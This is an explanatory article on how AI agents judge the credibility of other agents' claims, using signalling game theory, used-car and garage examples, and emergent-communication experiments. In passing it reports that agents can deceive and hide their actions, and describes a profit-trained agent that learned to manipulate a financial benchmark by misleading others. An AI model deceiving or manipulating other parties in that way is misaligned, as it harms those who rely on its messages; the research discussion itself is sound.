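# How AI agents judge the credibility of other agents' signals, and how to inspect those judgements

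## What it means for a signal to be credible to an agent

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Many agents now receive factual claims, offers, promises and occasionally threats from other agents. A message is credible to an agent when the agent has reason to believe it, usually because the sender would have been less likely to send it if it were false.

A *signal* is anything one agent says or does from which another can infer something hidden, such as a fact, a plan or an intention. For example, a seller's agent might tell a buyer's agent that a used car is in good condition. The seller's agent is the *sender*, and it knows something about the car that the buyer's agent, the *receiver*, cannot see. The seller's agent's statement is a signal, as is a low asking price or a refusal to allow a test drive.

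Agents have begun to trade in roughly this way. According to Dagens PS's *AI-agenter tar över bilköpet i Sverige*, ChatGPT and Claude have been able since 27 November 2026 to search the live stock of Carla, a Swedish electric car dealer, compare cars and take a purchase as far as the deposit. Prothom Alo's *মানুষের মতো দর–কষাকষি করতে এআই এজেন্টকে প্রশিক্ষণ দিচ্ছে অ্যানথ্রপিক* describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which staff traded books through agents that negotiated on both sides. Agents instructed to bargain hard got slightly better deals.

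*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains the buyer's difficulty using the economist George Akerlof's well-known 1970 example of the used-car market. The owner of a good car wants the buyer to know its condition, but the buyer cannot rely on the owner's report because the owner of a bad car has an incentive to give the same one. As a result, a good car may go unsold.

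The seller's bare statement that the car is sound is *cheap talk*, a term that *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) applies to communication that costs nothing, binds nobody and can't be verified. A one-year warranty is a *costly signal*, meaning one that costs a dishonest sender more than an honest one. Suppose repairs under the warranty would cost the seller an average of €100 for a sound car and €3,000 for an unsound one, and convincing the buyer is worth €1,500 to the seller. Then the seller gains by offering the warranty only if the car is sound. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) uses the textbook example of a good grade in an arduous course, which is hard to get without the aptitude it signals.

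The seller might instead make a *verifiable claim*, one that the buyer can check, such as a claim about the state of the brakes. Checking usually costs money, here a mechanic's fee. Or the seller might make a *commitment*, a promise that is hard to break, such as a promise of a refund. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" commitment devices, which attach a penalty to going back on one's word, from "hard" ones, which remove the option. A refund clause in a contract is a soft device, while money that a third party holds until the buyer is satisfied is close to a hard one. Carla, the Swedish dealer, relies on fixed prices and a 14-day right of return to make buying easy for agents, so its customers depend less on what it says about any one car.

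### How far a message should move the receiver

The standard measure of a signal's force is the *likelihood ratio*: the probability that the sender would send the message if it were true, divided by the probability that the sender would send it if it were false. By Bayes's rule, the receiver multiplies its prior odds by this number:

odds after the message = odds before × P(message if sound) / P(message if unsound)

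Suppose that 60 of every 100 cars on the market are sound, so the buyer starts at a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. One seller calls every car sound, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the buyer stays at 0.6. Another seller calls every sound car sound, but only 20% of the unsound ones. The ratio is then 1/0.2 = 5, which raises the odds to 7.5 to 1 and the probability to 7.5/8.5, or about 0.88. Counting cars gives the same result, because the second seller recommends 60 sound cars and 8 unsound ones, and 60/68 is about 0.88. The lack of a recommendation from this seller is also informative, since the other 32 cars are all unsound.

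Both sellers use the same word but differ in when they use it, so a receiver cannot judge credibility from the wording alone. It also needs to know something about the sender's habits or motives. Warranties, inspections and refund clauses make a message more credible by making senders less likely to send it when it is false.

Cheap talk can also be credible if the sender has no reason to mislead. If a car dealer earns the same margin on a van and a hatchback, a family of six has good reason to believe the dealer's advice that the van suits them better. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that it is never credible because it has no direct effect on payoffs. When interests partly conflict, equilibrium analysis is needed to work out how credible talk remains. It derives the sender's behavior from its incentives,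 whereas the car example simply assumes that behavior.

Requests and threats follow a similar logic. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) notes that a request to "buy this one" persuades only if the receiver believes the sender tends to make it when complying is good for the receiver. The paper also quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's example of a threat, "One more step and I shoot", which deters only if stopping prevents the shot. If the chance of harm is the same either way, the target gains nothing by giving in. A threat also fails when the sender would not carry it out. Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes the simplest case, in which the target has already refused and carrying out the threat would only harm the threatener. A target that foresees this can ignore the threat. For example, a buyer can ignore a seller's agent that threatens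 to scrap the car unless the buyer pays within the hour, unless the agent has a reputation to keep up or has bound itself in advance.

### Truth, reliance and suspicion

A credible signal can be false. Of the scrupulous seller's 68 recommendations, 8 are false, and the buyer has as much reason to believe those as the rest. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) states more generally that a signal's effect depends on its credibility, whether it is honest or a bluff. A true signal can also lack credibility. If 95% of the cars were sound, the seller who recommends everything would be right 95% of the time but would still tell the buyer nothing about which cars are sound. Counting only how often an agent believes true messages therefore does not measure whether it recognises credible ones.

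The receiver's *reliability estimate* is the probability it assigns to a message being true or a promise being kept. *Reliance* is how far its action moves towards what the message recommends. Different reliability estimates can lead to the same reliance. Suppose a sound car is worth €10,000 to the buyer and an unsound one €4,000. If the buyer's estimate is 0.6 for the indiscriminate seller and 0.88 for the scrupulous one, the car is worth €7,600 on average from the first and about €9,300 from the second. At a price of €8,000 the buyer should buy only from the scrupulous seller. At €7,000 it should buy from both, and at €9,500 from neither. Someone who watches only the purchases would see the difference between the estimates at €8,000 but not at the other two prices.

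An agent can also rely on a signal without estimating how reliable it is. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) studies groups of language models that see one another's answers. It distinguishes models that use their peers' answers without knowing how reliable those peers are from models that adapt to each peer's past performance.

Judging credibility well takes *vigilance*, which means adjusting reliance to a sender's competence and motives. Vigilance includes accepting good advice, so suspicion alone is a poor substitute. *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021) includes "deaf" agents, which ignore the content of what others tell them. Lies cannot mislead them, but they also lose all the honest information and learn very slowly. Other agents listen and look for signs of lying, such as a speaker's blush. "Critical" agents also weigh how surprising a message is, but this is easy to exploit, presumably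 because a liar can stick to what the listener already believes. A fair test of vigilance needs honest senders as well as liars, because a buyer that refuses every car would get a perfect score if all the sellers lied.

### Four questions about a trained agent

A trained agent chooses its actions using a *policy*, a mapping from what it observes to what it does. In a hand-written program, a researcher could look up the rule for handling the seller's message, but a trained agent has no line of code that states this rule. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. A *language-model agent* is a model trained on large amounts of text that reads messages and acts by writing replies or calling software tools. Both kinds of agent usually run on neural networks. A network's *activations*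 are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input.

Four separate questions arise about such an agent.

- **Does its behaviour differ?** A researcher can show the buyer the same car at the same price with the same statement, once from each seller, and compare the bids. A gap shows that the buyer responds to something. That might be the sellers' records, or it might be a cue that happened to go with honesty during training, such as a name or a tone.
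- **Is its estimate right?** The correct answers in the example are 0.6 and 0.88, and a buyer that favours the scrupulous seller may still be far from both. *Calibration*, the match between probabilities and how often things turn out true, is only part of the answer. If the two sellers offer equally many cars, 120 of their 168 recommendations are true, so a buyer that gives 0.71 to every recommendation is well calibrated overall and cannot tell the sellers apart.
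- **Does the network represent the estimate?** Dafoe and colleagues point out that an agent's predictions about others may be explicit, as when it plans with a model of the world, or merely implicit in a strategy that training has fitted to the others' behaviour. A buyer could bid well through a patchwork of habits, with no internal quantity that stands for the seller's reliability.
- **Can the agent report it?** Asked how far it trusts the seller, the buyer may give an answer that matches its bids, or one that merely sounds right. Human writing is full of warnings about used-car dealers, and a language model can repeat them while it pays the full price.

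Answering yes to one question does not settle the others, though some combinations of answers would be odd. For example, an agent probably couldn't report its estimate accurately, except by luck, if nothing in the network carried the information.

Researchers use the word "introspect" for two different activities here. In the first, inspection, a researcher reads the agent's activations, for instance with a probe (a small model trained to predict a property from them), or alters them to see whether the bid changes. In the second, self-report, the agent describes its own assessment, either when asked or while it reasons. Inspection gives evidence about whether the network represents an estimate, and self-report gives evidence about whether the agent can state it. When the two disagree, there is no general reason to prefer the agent's account.

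### Where the question came from

Clifton's research agenda, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2020, was about preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. It defined credibility as whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. Clifton suspected that AI might make credibility harder to establish in some respects, because AI systems lack the hard-to-fake signals of intention that humans have evolved, such as visible anger. But software may be open to inspection in a way that people are not. Clifton therefore suggested that the credibility of an agent's commitments probably depends on how interpretable the agent is to others, and asked how interpretable agents would be if they were trained alongside other agents.

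That question concerns whether others can look inside the sender and see that it means what it says. The same tools can be used to inspect a receiver's judgement. Clifton cautions that two robots may read each other's source code and find that both programs choose to cooperate, but this does not establish that a program's output actually moves the finger on the button. Likewise, a researcher who finds an estimate of the seller's reliability inside a network has yet to show that the estimate affects the bid.

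In a December 2020 survey of cooperation as a field of AI research, Dafoe and colleagues asked whether agents with conflicting interests can trust one another to communicate honestly, and whether they can detect dishonesty and deception. They also distinguished failures of information from failures of commitment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both may still defect even if they understand the situation perfectly. A commitment to cooperate if and only if the other player does would solve the problem, but only if the receiver can tell it from an empty promise.

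Hammond and colleagues apply these concerns to language-model agents. They expect agents to be trusted little by default, because agents can persuade, deceive and hide what they do, and because their owners can run them remotely and create or delete them easily. More capable models will not necessarily fix this, since the bargaining failures they discuss come from incentives, not a lack of ability. Greater capability can even make the problem worse. They cite an experiment by Shearer and colleagues (2023) in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading others about the state of the market.

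Hammond and colleagues call a commitment credible when other actors *believe* that the committed party will follow through, whereas Clifton requires that they have *reason* to believe it. An ideally rational receiver would believe exactly when it had reason to, so the two definitions would agree. But a trained agent may believe without reason, or fail to believe despite having reason, and a definition based only on belief would hide both errors. We therefore use "credible" in Clifton's sense.

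Better judgement of credibility also has drawbacks. Hammond and colleagues call the power to commit "dual-use" and give the example of ransomware, where extortion is more profitable if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's files. An agent acting for the victim that correctly recognises such a promise has a reason to pay that a less perceptive agent would lack.

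## What an ideal receiver should believe

The buyer in the used-car example knew how often each seller recommended an unsound car. A receiver rarely has such figures for a sender it has just met, but it may know what the sender wants. It can then use game theory to derive the sender's habits. The main tool is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing its own strategy alone.

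*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the standard model. The sender learns a hidden fact, which economists call its *type*, and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and then acts. In equilibrium, each type of sender picks the signal that serves it best given how the receiver responds, and the receiver picks the best action given its beliefs about the sender's type. The receiver must form those beliefs by applying Bayes's rule to the sender's strategy, so its likelihood ratios have to match how senders actually behave. The receiver learns the sender's type in a *separating* equilibrium, where each type sends a different signal, and learns nothing about it in a *pooling* equilibrium, where all types send the same signal.

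### Shared interests

All car sellers want a high price, whatever they know about the car, so a buyer learns nothing from their cheap talk. A receiver can learn from cheap talk only if senders who know different things want the receiver to act differently.

A garage that advises a car owner on repairs can meet this condition. Let *t* be the amount of work the car needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The owner wants to buy exactly *t*. The garage earns a little more from bigger jobs, so it would like the owner to buy *t* + *b*, where *b* is the garage's *bias*. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the work done and the amount it wants. The owner knows *b* but not *t*. This is a simple case of the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982).

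If *b* = 0.1 and the owner took every figure at face value, a garage whose car needed 0.5 would report 0.6. An owner who expected this would subtract 0.1, the garage would then add 0.2, and so on without end. A coarser vocabulary stops the inflation. Suppose the garage says only "small job" or "big job", with the dividing line at 0.3. The owner responds with the average job in each category, which is 0.15 for "small job" and 0.65 for "big job". A garage whose car needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it is indifferent. A garage whose car needs 0.2 would like to exaggerate slightly, but saying "big job" would move the owner to 0.65, so it truthfully says "small job".

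Crawford and Sobel showed that, in equilibrium, the sender always divides the range into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

In the garage example, the sender is indifferent at each boundary, so every interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the shortest of *N* intervals has length *L*, the lengths add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1. Since *L* must be positive, the number of distinguishable messages is the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. The table gives this number for several biases and shows how much the messages reduce the owner's expected squared error compared with hearing nothing.

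| Bias *b* | Distinguishable messages | Reduction in the owner's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

An ideal owner therefore doesn't sort garages into honest and dishonest ones. It reads each message as coarsely as the garage's bias requires.

Sobel's survey describes two ways to get more information from biased senders. A garage that would exaggerate the wear on both the brakes and the tyres can sometimes credibly say that the brakes are worse, because a comparison leaves less room to exaggerate both. The owner can also ask two garages that know the truth. If their biases are small, honest reports from both can be an equilibrium, because the owner can respond to any disagreement in a way that neither garage likes.

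### Why ignoring cheap talk can be rational

The garage game has another equilibrium, in which the owner ignores every message and always buys 0.5. Since nothing the garage says makes a difference, it may as well say the same thing about every car, and then the owner is right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a *babbling* equilibrium. Sobel explains that every cheap-talk game that has an equilibrium has a babbling one, even if the two players want exactly the same outcome.

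A trained agent may ignore messages because it learned alongside senders whose messages meant nothing, so ignoring them doesn't show that the agent is incompetent.

Economists have looked for reasons to rule out babbling. Farrell proposed a test that relies on the literal meaning of words, in which a receiver should believe a claim if the senders who would gain from being believed are exactly those for whom it is true. Suppose the owner always buys 0.5 and the garage announces that the car needs more than 0.53. An owner who believed this would buy about 0.77. Garages whose cars need more than 0.53 prefer 0.77 to 0.5, and the others prefer 0.5, so the claim passes the test and babbling is ruled out. But the claim "more than 0.63" rules out the two-message equilibrium in the same way, and the test leaves no equilibrium in this game. Sobel agrees with Rabin that the test excludes too much.

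Kartik introduced a milder condition, that the sender with the lowest *t* should not prefer to reveal it. A garage whose car needs no work wants to sell 0.1. Under babbling it sells 0.5, so it would rather admit the truth and sell nothing. In the two-message equilibrium it sells 0.15, which it prefers to selling nothing because 0.15 is closer to 0.1. In this game the condition selects the equilibrium with the most messages.

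An experimenter can avoid the problem by fixing the sender's behaviour in advance. If a script makes a seller follow the scrupulous seller's rule whatever the buyer does, there is one correct way to read its recommendations. Ignoring the seller is then a mistake for any buyer that knows the rule or has had enough experience to learn it.

### Signals that cost a liar more

The warranty in the used-car example worked because only the seller of a sound car gained by offering it. In general, a signal is credible when being believed is worth more than the signal costs an honest sender but less than it costs a dishonest one. If being believed is worth 10 to a seller, and a signal costs an honest seller 4 and a dishonest one 12, only honest sellers send it. A signal's credibility depends on the stakes. If being believed were worth 15, dishonest sellers would send the signal too, and the buyer would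 learn nothing from it.

The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In its example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, and it doesn't change what they produce. An employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises a worker's wage by 1. The more productive workers will pay for *y*\* units if *y*\* is below 2, and the less productive ones won't if it is above 1, so any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly.

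Spence calls it a critical assumption that the signal costs less for more capable workers. If being believed is worth 10 to both an honest and a dishonest seller, and the signal costs each of them 4, both will send it and the buyer can't use it to tell them apart. A signal that costs both the same can still distinguish them if the dishonest seller gains less from being believed. A fee of 4 would deter a dishonest seller who would gain only 3, perhaps because the buyer would discover the truth and never return.

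Accurate signalling can also be wasteful. If 80% of workers are productive and nobody signals, everyone earns the average product of 1.8. With an education threshold of 1.5, the productive workers earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, leaving them with 1.25. The others earn 1. Everyone is worse off, although the employer now judges each worker correctly.

Spence thinks of equilibrium as a set of beliefs that experience does not contradict. The employer hires people, observes how productive they are and revises its beliefs until new hires stop surprising it. An agent that learns by trial and error goes through a similar process, but experience cannot test a belief about a signal that nobody sends. Theorists have proposed rules for such signals. One of them, the *intuitive criterion*, tells the receiver to rule out any type of sender that could not gain from the signal however the receiver responded,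 provided some other type could. In the example with costs of 4 and 12, a buyer that had never seen the signal should still attribute it to an honest seller, because a dishonest one would lose 2 even if it convinced the buyer. An unfamiliar signal can therefore help test whether an agent reasons about incentives, because an agent that only remembers how often past signals proved true has no record to use.

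### Evidence the receiver can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of *verifiable disclosure*, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. In the disclosure models, the receiver's main difficulty is working out what to infer when the sender withholds information.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the example of students who can show an employer their transcript, and whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose only students above 3.8 show it. The silent students then average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by disclosing. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, and students above 2.45 want to disclose too. This continues until silence implies a grade average of 2.0. Economists call this process *unravelling*, and Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025) credits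 it to independent work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. In equilibrium, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst that is consistent with the salesman's report, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything relevant. Ignoring the salesman is also a Nash equilibrium, but Milgrom considers it unreasonable because the buyer would have to disregard even precise proof. He excludes it by requiring the buyer to act in its own interest after every possible report. A receiver can therefore be rational in ignoring cheap talk, but not in ignoring a proven and relevant fact.

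Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. If a salesman has ten test results and the buyer can take in three, the salesman shows the best three. The buyer should infer that none of the other seven is better than the worst of those three.

Unravelling needs strong assumptions. Duke University lists two: that the sender always has the information and the receiver knows this, and that disclosure is free. If showing a transcript instead costs a student the equivalent of 0.3 grade points, students below 2.6 stay silent, and the employer should put a silent student at 2.3.

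The other assumption fails when a sender may have no evidence to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information whose release would affect the firm's share price but not its future earnings. In the model that Smith takes from Dye, the sender may be uninformed and has no way to prove it. Suppose that 50 out of every 100 students have no transcript, and that these 50 average 3.0. Students with poor transcripts can stay silent too, and in equilibrium those below about 2.83 do. There are about 21 of them, averaging 2.41, so the silent students as a whole average 2.83. If only 10% of students lacked a transcript, the silent students would average about 2.48. The right inference from silence therefore depends on how likely the sender was to have evidence, and a receiver that always assumes the worst would often be unfair to senders who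 had none.

### Track records

If a sender's motives are unknown, its past behaviour may reveal them. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver who must decide whether to trust such a sender. The sender becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, so even a hostile sender has a reason to be helpful for a while.

Suppose a sender is equally likely to be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who tells the truth 80% of the time. Each message that proves true multiplies the odds of "friend" by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After five true messages the probability of a friend is 0.75, and after ten it is 0.90, because only 11% of enemies get through ten messages without a lie. One exposed lie reduces the probability to zero, since friends never lie. If the enemy kept to its old habit, its next message would still be true 80% of the time, but it may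 lie more often now that it has no reputation to protect.

Honest senders make mistakes, and allowing for this makes the result less extreme. If a friend is wrong 2% of the time, ten true messages raise the probability that the sender is a friend to 0.88, and one false message then lowers it to 0.43. The sender needs about eleven more true messages to bring it back to 0.88.

A fixed 80% is a simplification, because Sobel's theory also describes when an agent gains by giving up its reputation for a one-time benefit. Suppose the receiver's trust is worth 10 to the enemy in each future deal, and a lie today would bring in 30. The lie would lose the enemy 100 if ten deals remain but only 20 if two remain, so it gains by lying only in the second case. An ideal receiver should therefore rely less on a good record when the stakes jump or the relationship is about to end. A sufficiently patient enemy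 tells the truth every time until it tells that lie, so until then a clean record does not distinguish it from a friend.

### Threats and commitments

The Effective Altruism Foundation version of Clifton's research agenda models an empty threat as a game. The target gives in or refuses, and then the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
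|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | 5 | −5 |
| Target refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses, threatener carries out the threat | −2 | −10 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the threatener plans to carry out the threat and the target gives in. The target prefers −5 to −10, and the threatener loses nothing by its plan because the target never refuses. But if the target did refuse, the threatener would get −2 by carrying out the threat and 0 by backing down, so it would back down. *Subgame perfect equilibrium* excludes such plans by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach. In the subgame perfect equilibrium of this game, the target refuses and the threatener backs down.

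The threatener can make its threat credible by committing to it. If it first deposits 3 that it will lose by backing down, backing down yields −3 and carrying out the threat yields −2, so the target should give in. If the target is unsure whether the deposit is real, it should compare the 5 it loses by giving in with its expected loss from refusing, which is 10 times the probability that the deposit is real. It should therefore give in when that probability exceeds one half. Likewise, a promise is credible if the sender will still prefer to keep it after the receiver has done its part.

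Repetition can also make threats credible if there is a little uncertainty about the players' payoffs. In Selten's chain-store game, a chain faces a possible competitor in one town after another, and fighting a competitor costs more than sharing the market. Without uncertainty, the chain has no reason to fight in the last town, so it has none in the second-last, and so on back to the first. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that if there is a slight chance that the chain gains from fighting, even a chain that loses money by fighting has reason to fight early on, to keep competitors in doubt.

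People do not always behave as subgame perfection predicts. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. The theory predicts that the second player will accept almost any offer, but people typically reject unfair ones. The Effective Altruism Foundation's text treats these rejections as equivalent to carrying out a costly threat, and suggests that AI systems might acquire similar habits from training. A receiver that dismissed every costly threat as empty could therefore misjudge such a system.

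### What each added ability buys

The models above assume a receiver with unlimited powers of inference, but the simulated agents in *A Reputation Game Simulation* have limited ones. The agents talk about one another's honesty, and liars "blush" 10% of the time. The five kinds of receiver differ in what information they use.

| Receiver | What it uses | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf | Blushes and the speaker's reputation, but not the content | Learned slowly, but got the tendencies right |
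| Naive | The content of every message, which it always believes | Adopts an extreme boast the first time it hears one |
| Uncritical | Content, reputation, blushes and confessions | Learned much more accurately, but soon came to believe a persistent boaster |
| Critical | The same, plus how far a message departs from its own beliefs | Resisted the boaster at first, then partly gave way |
| Smart | The same, plus a model of what the speaker believes and intends | Identified the boaster after some wavering |

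A confession is a statement that makes the speaker look much worse than the listener had thought, so the listener can assume it is honest.

The boaster repeatedly claimed near-perfect honesty over 75 rounds. Critical agents that were initially sceptical became more sceptical, but after five rounds their opinion of the boaster began to rise. These agents judge how surprising a message is by comparing it with the median of their last ten surprises, and the boasts had raised that median so much that further boasts no longer seemed unusual. The agent with the lowest initial opinion of the boaster had the biggest surprises and was affected most. Eventually, all the agents' opinions of the boaster fell again. When three critical agents could communicate with each other, two of them came to trust each other and distrust the boaster, while the third stopped communicating with them and was deceived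 more than before. When that third agent was smart, it eventually recognised that the boaster was dishonest and helped convince the other two.

These propaganda results come from single runs, so they show how each outcome can arise but not how often it does. Modelling other minds also helps liars. In another run, a smart but mostly dishonest agent targeted its lies better and kept the others from recognising how honest a third agent was. Honesty did not guarantee credibility. Over 100 runs with ordinary agents, which listen critically, an agent that told the truth 97% of the time had an average reputation of only about 0.65, partly because its honest opinions often contradicted what the others believed.

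Even the smart receiver is not ideal, because it stores a separate estimate for each agent. When two agents accuse each other, it cannot record that exactly one of them must be lying. An ideal receiver would keep track of such connections.

### Where the standard runs out

The standard model assumes that the sender and receiver have the same prior beliefs, and that each knows this. Real receivers have different priors. If one buyer thinks 60% of cars are sound and another thinks 30%, a recommendation with a likelihood ratio of 5 should bring the first to 0.88 and the second to 0.68. Their conclusions differ even though both interpreted the message correctly. An experimenter therefore has to tell the agent the base rate, or measure how much its odds change instead of its final odds.

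The standard model also assumes that the receiver knows the sender's incentives. Suppose the car owner believes the garage's bias is 0.1 when it is really 0.25. The owner still responds with 0.15 and 0.65, but the garage says "big job" whenever the car needs more than 0.15. Those cars need 0.575 on average, so the owner buys too much work without making a logical error. Experts can misjudge motives too. Smith notes that company managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, possibly because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour.

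A third difficulty is that many games have several equilibria. An employer used to Spence's threshold of 1.8 would reject productive workers from a market where the threshold is 1.2, even though employers' beliefs in each market are correct for that market. For an experiment, the best response to the senders the agent faces is usually a safer standard than any particular equilibrium.

### Predictions that a test can check

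The theory makes its clearest predictions about what happens when the wording of a message stays the same and one of the conditions behind it changes. Reliance should then vary as follows, provided the decision is close enough for a change in belief to affect it:

- Reliance on cheap talk should fall as the sender's interests move away from the receiver's. It should recover if the sender no longer gains by misleading.
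- A costlier signal should increase reliance if the extra cost falls mainly on dishonest senders and honest ones can still afford it. Raising the sender's gain from belief above the liar's cost should destroy the effect.
- Proof should count fully whatever the sender's motives. Silence should lower the receiver's estimate, and it should do so more when the sender probably had evidence.
- True messages should build trust gradually and an exposed lie should cost more than one true message earns. A good record should count for less when the sender has an unusually large amount to gain from lying.
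- A target should resist a threat that the threatener would lose by carrying out, and take the same threat seriously once backing down would cost the threatener even more.

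## Whether agents trained by reinforcement learning discount unreliable messages

Game theory predicts that a receiver should rely less on cheap talk as the sender's interests diverge from its own. Researchers have tested this in work on *emergent communication*, in which agents start with no language. The sender can send the receiver a few arbitrary symbols, and reinforcement learning trains both agents using rewards that depend on the outcome of a game. Any meaning a symbol acquires, and any weight the receiver gives it, comes from this training.

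Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2024 and used small networks or lookup tables. They are outdated as a guide to what AI can do, but their agents are simple enough that a researcher can often say exactly what the agents learned.

### Bargaining over a free channel

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own private value for each type of item, from 0 to 10 points. The agents took turns proposing a split, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If neither accepted within a randomly chosen limit of 4 to 10 turns, both got nothing.

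The agents had up to two channels. The first showed each agent the other's proposed split, which bound the proposer if accepted. The second carried cheap talk, as strings of arbitrary symbols. In games with only the second channel, an agent had to accept or refuse a split it could not see. Training ran for 500,000 batches of 128 games. Some agents were rewarded only for their own points, while "prosocial" agents were rewarded for the pair's total.

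Exchanging symbols (cheap talk) did not help self-interested agents. They reached 75% of the best possible joint score with cheap talk alone, 77% with no communication, and 87% with both cheap talk and visible proposals. Prosocial agents reached 99% with cheap talk and 95% without communication. Cao and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the agents' private values from their messages. For agents that moved second, the classifier was right 81% of the time if the agent was prosocial and 25% if it was self-interested, against a chance level of about 20%. Self-interested agents mostly repeated a single symbol.

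This looks like the babbling equilibrium. But the experiment cannot show that self-interested receivers discount unreliable messages, because they never received reliable messages and might have ignored an honest sender too.

Crawford and Sobel's theory allows some communication when conflicts of interest are small. In the garage game, messages carried some information at every bias below 0.25. Cao and colleagues read the theory as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount, so they take their result to agree with it. But two bargainers who value different fruit have a good deal in common, and their agents may have failed to communicate because they didn't learn how, rather than because the theory rules it out. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, lists a similar negative result from 2019 for self-interested agents in social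 dilemmas. Language models already share a language, and in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) cheap talk raised their joint efficiency in competitive negotiations from 18% to 63%.

### How much conflict communication survives

In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues gradually varied the conflict of interest between a sender and a receiver. Each agent wanted the receiver to pick a particular point on a circle, and the farther apart the two points were, the more their interests diverged. Agents trained with standard learning algorithms communicated in proportion to their shared interest, including in partly competitive games. The researchers also returned to the negotiation game but could not reproduce the earlier cheap-talk result. They found that communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it, and that a slight change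 to the game was enough to get competing agents to communicate.

They also distinguish communication from manipulation. A message can change what a receiver does and leave it worse off, so we have to look at a receiver's payoff to tell whether its strong response to messages means it is well informed or badly fooled.

*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) offers the closest comparison with theory. It simulates a version of the Crawford-Sobel game with six evenly spaced states between 0 and 1, six messages and eleven actions. Both players used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each choice in each situation. After every round, the algorithm moves the entry for the choice just made slightly towards the reward received. Apart from these tables, the players had no memory of earlier rounds. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each level of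 bias and measured how much the messages revealed about the state.

The states are 0.2 apart, so full honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1. Beyond that, the sender would rather pass for the next state up. Above 0.3 only babbling remains, because even a sender in the lowest state would sooner be taken for the average of the other five, which is 0.6. Learned play nearly always settled into an equilibrium:

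- With a bias close to zero, the messages revealed the state completely.
- As the bias rose towards 0.1, the messages gradually became less informative, although full honesty was still an equilibrium.
- Between 0.1 and 0.3, play reached the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative.
- Above 0.3, the messages revealed nothing.

Receivers that trained with a more biased sender learned to rely on it less, roughly as theory prescribes. However, each simulation trained a new pair of agents, so no receiver had to distinguish an honest sender from a biased one.

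Learning from reward did not guarantee that the receiver benefited from listening. In one surprising case, when low states were more common than high ones, the receiver earned less than if it had ignored every message, and the sender earned more. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but they suspect this happened because several of the receiver's actions were equally good.

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) kept the Q-learning sender but paired it with an ideal receiver that always knows the sender's current strategy. When the sender and receiver have identical interests, any stable outcome in their baseline case achieves at least 98% of the possible gain from communication. When the sender is biased, they prove that no stable outcome exists. In their simulations, the biased sender used a single message for all states above some threshold.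 Below the threshold it revealed the state almost fully, but it kept switching to the message used for the next state up, so the meanings of the messages kept changing. Both agents still did better than in the best Crawford-Sobel equilibrium.

Condorelli and Furlan's simulated agents did settle into stable behaviour, perhaps because the receiver also learned by trial and error and so could not follow every change at once. If the meanings of messages do drift, a receiver that has stopped training will apply outdated meanings to the messages of a sender that is still learning. An experimenter could mistake this for gullibility.

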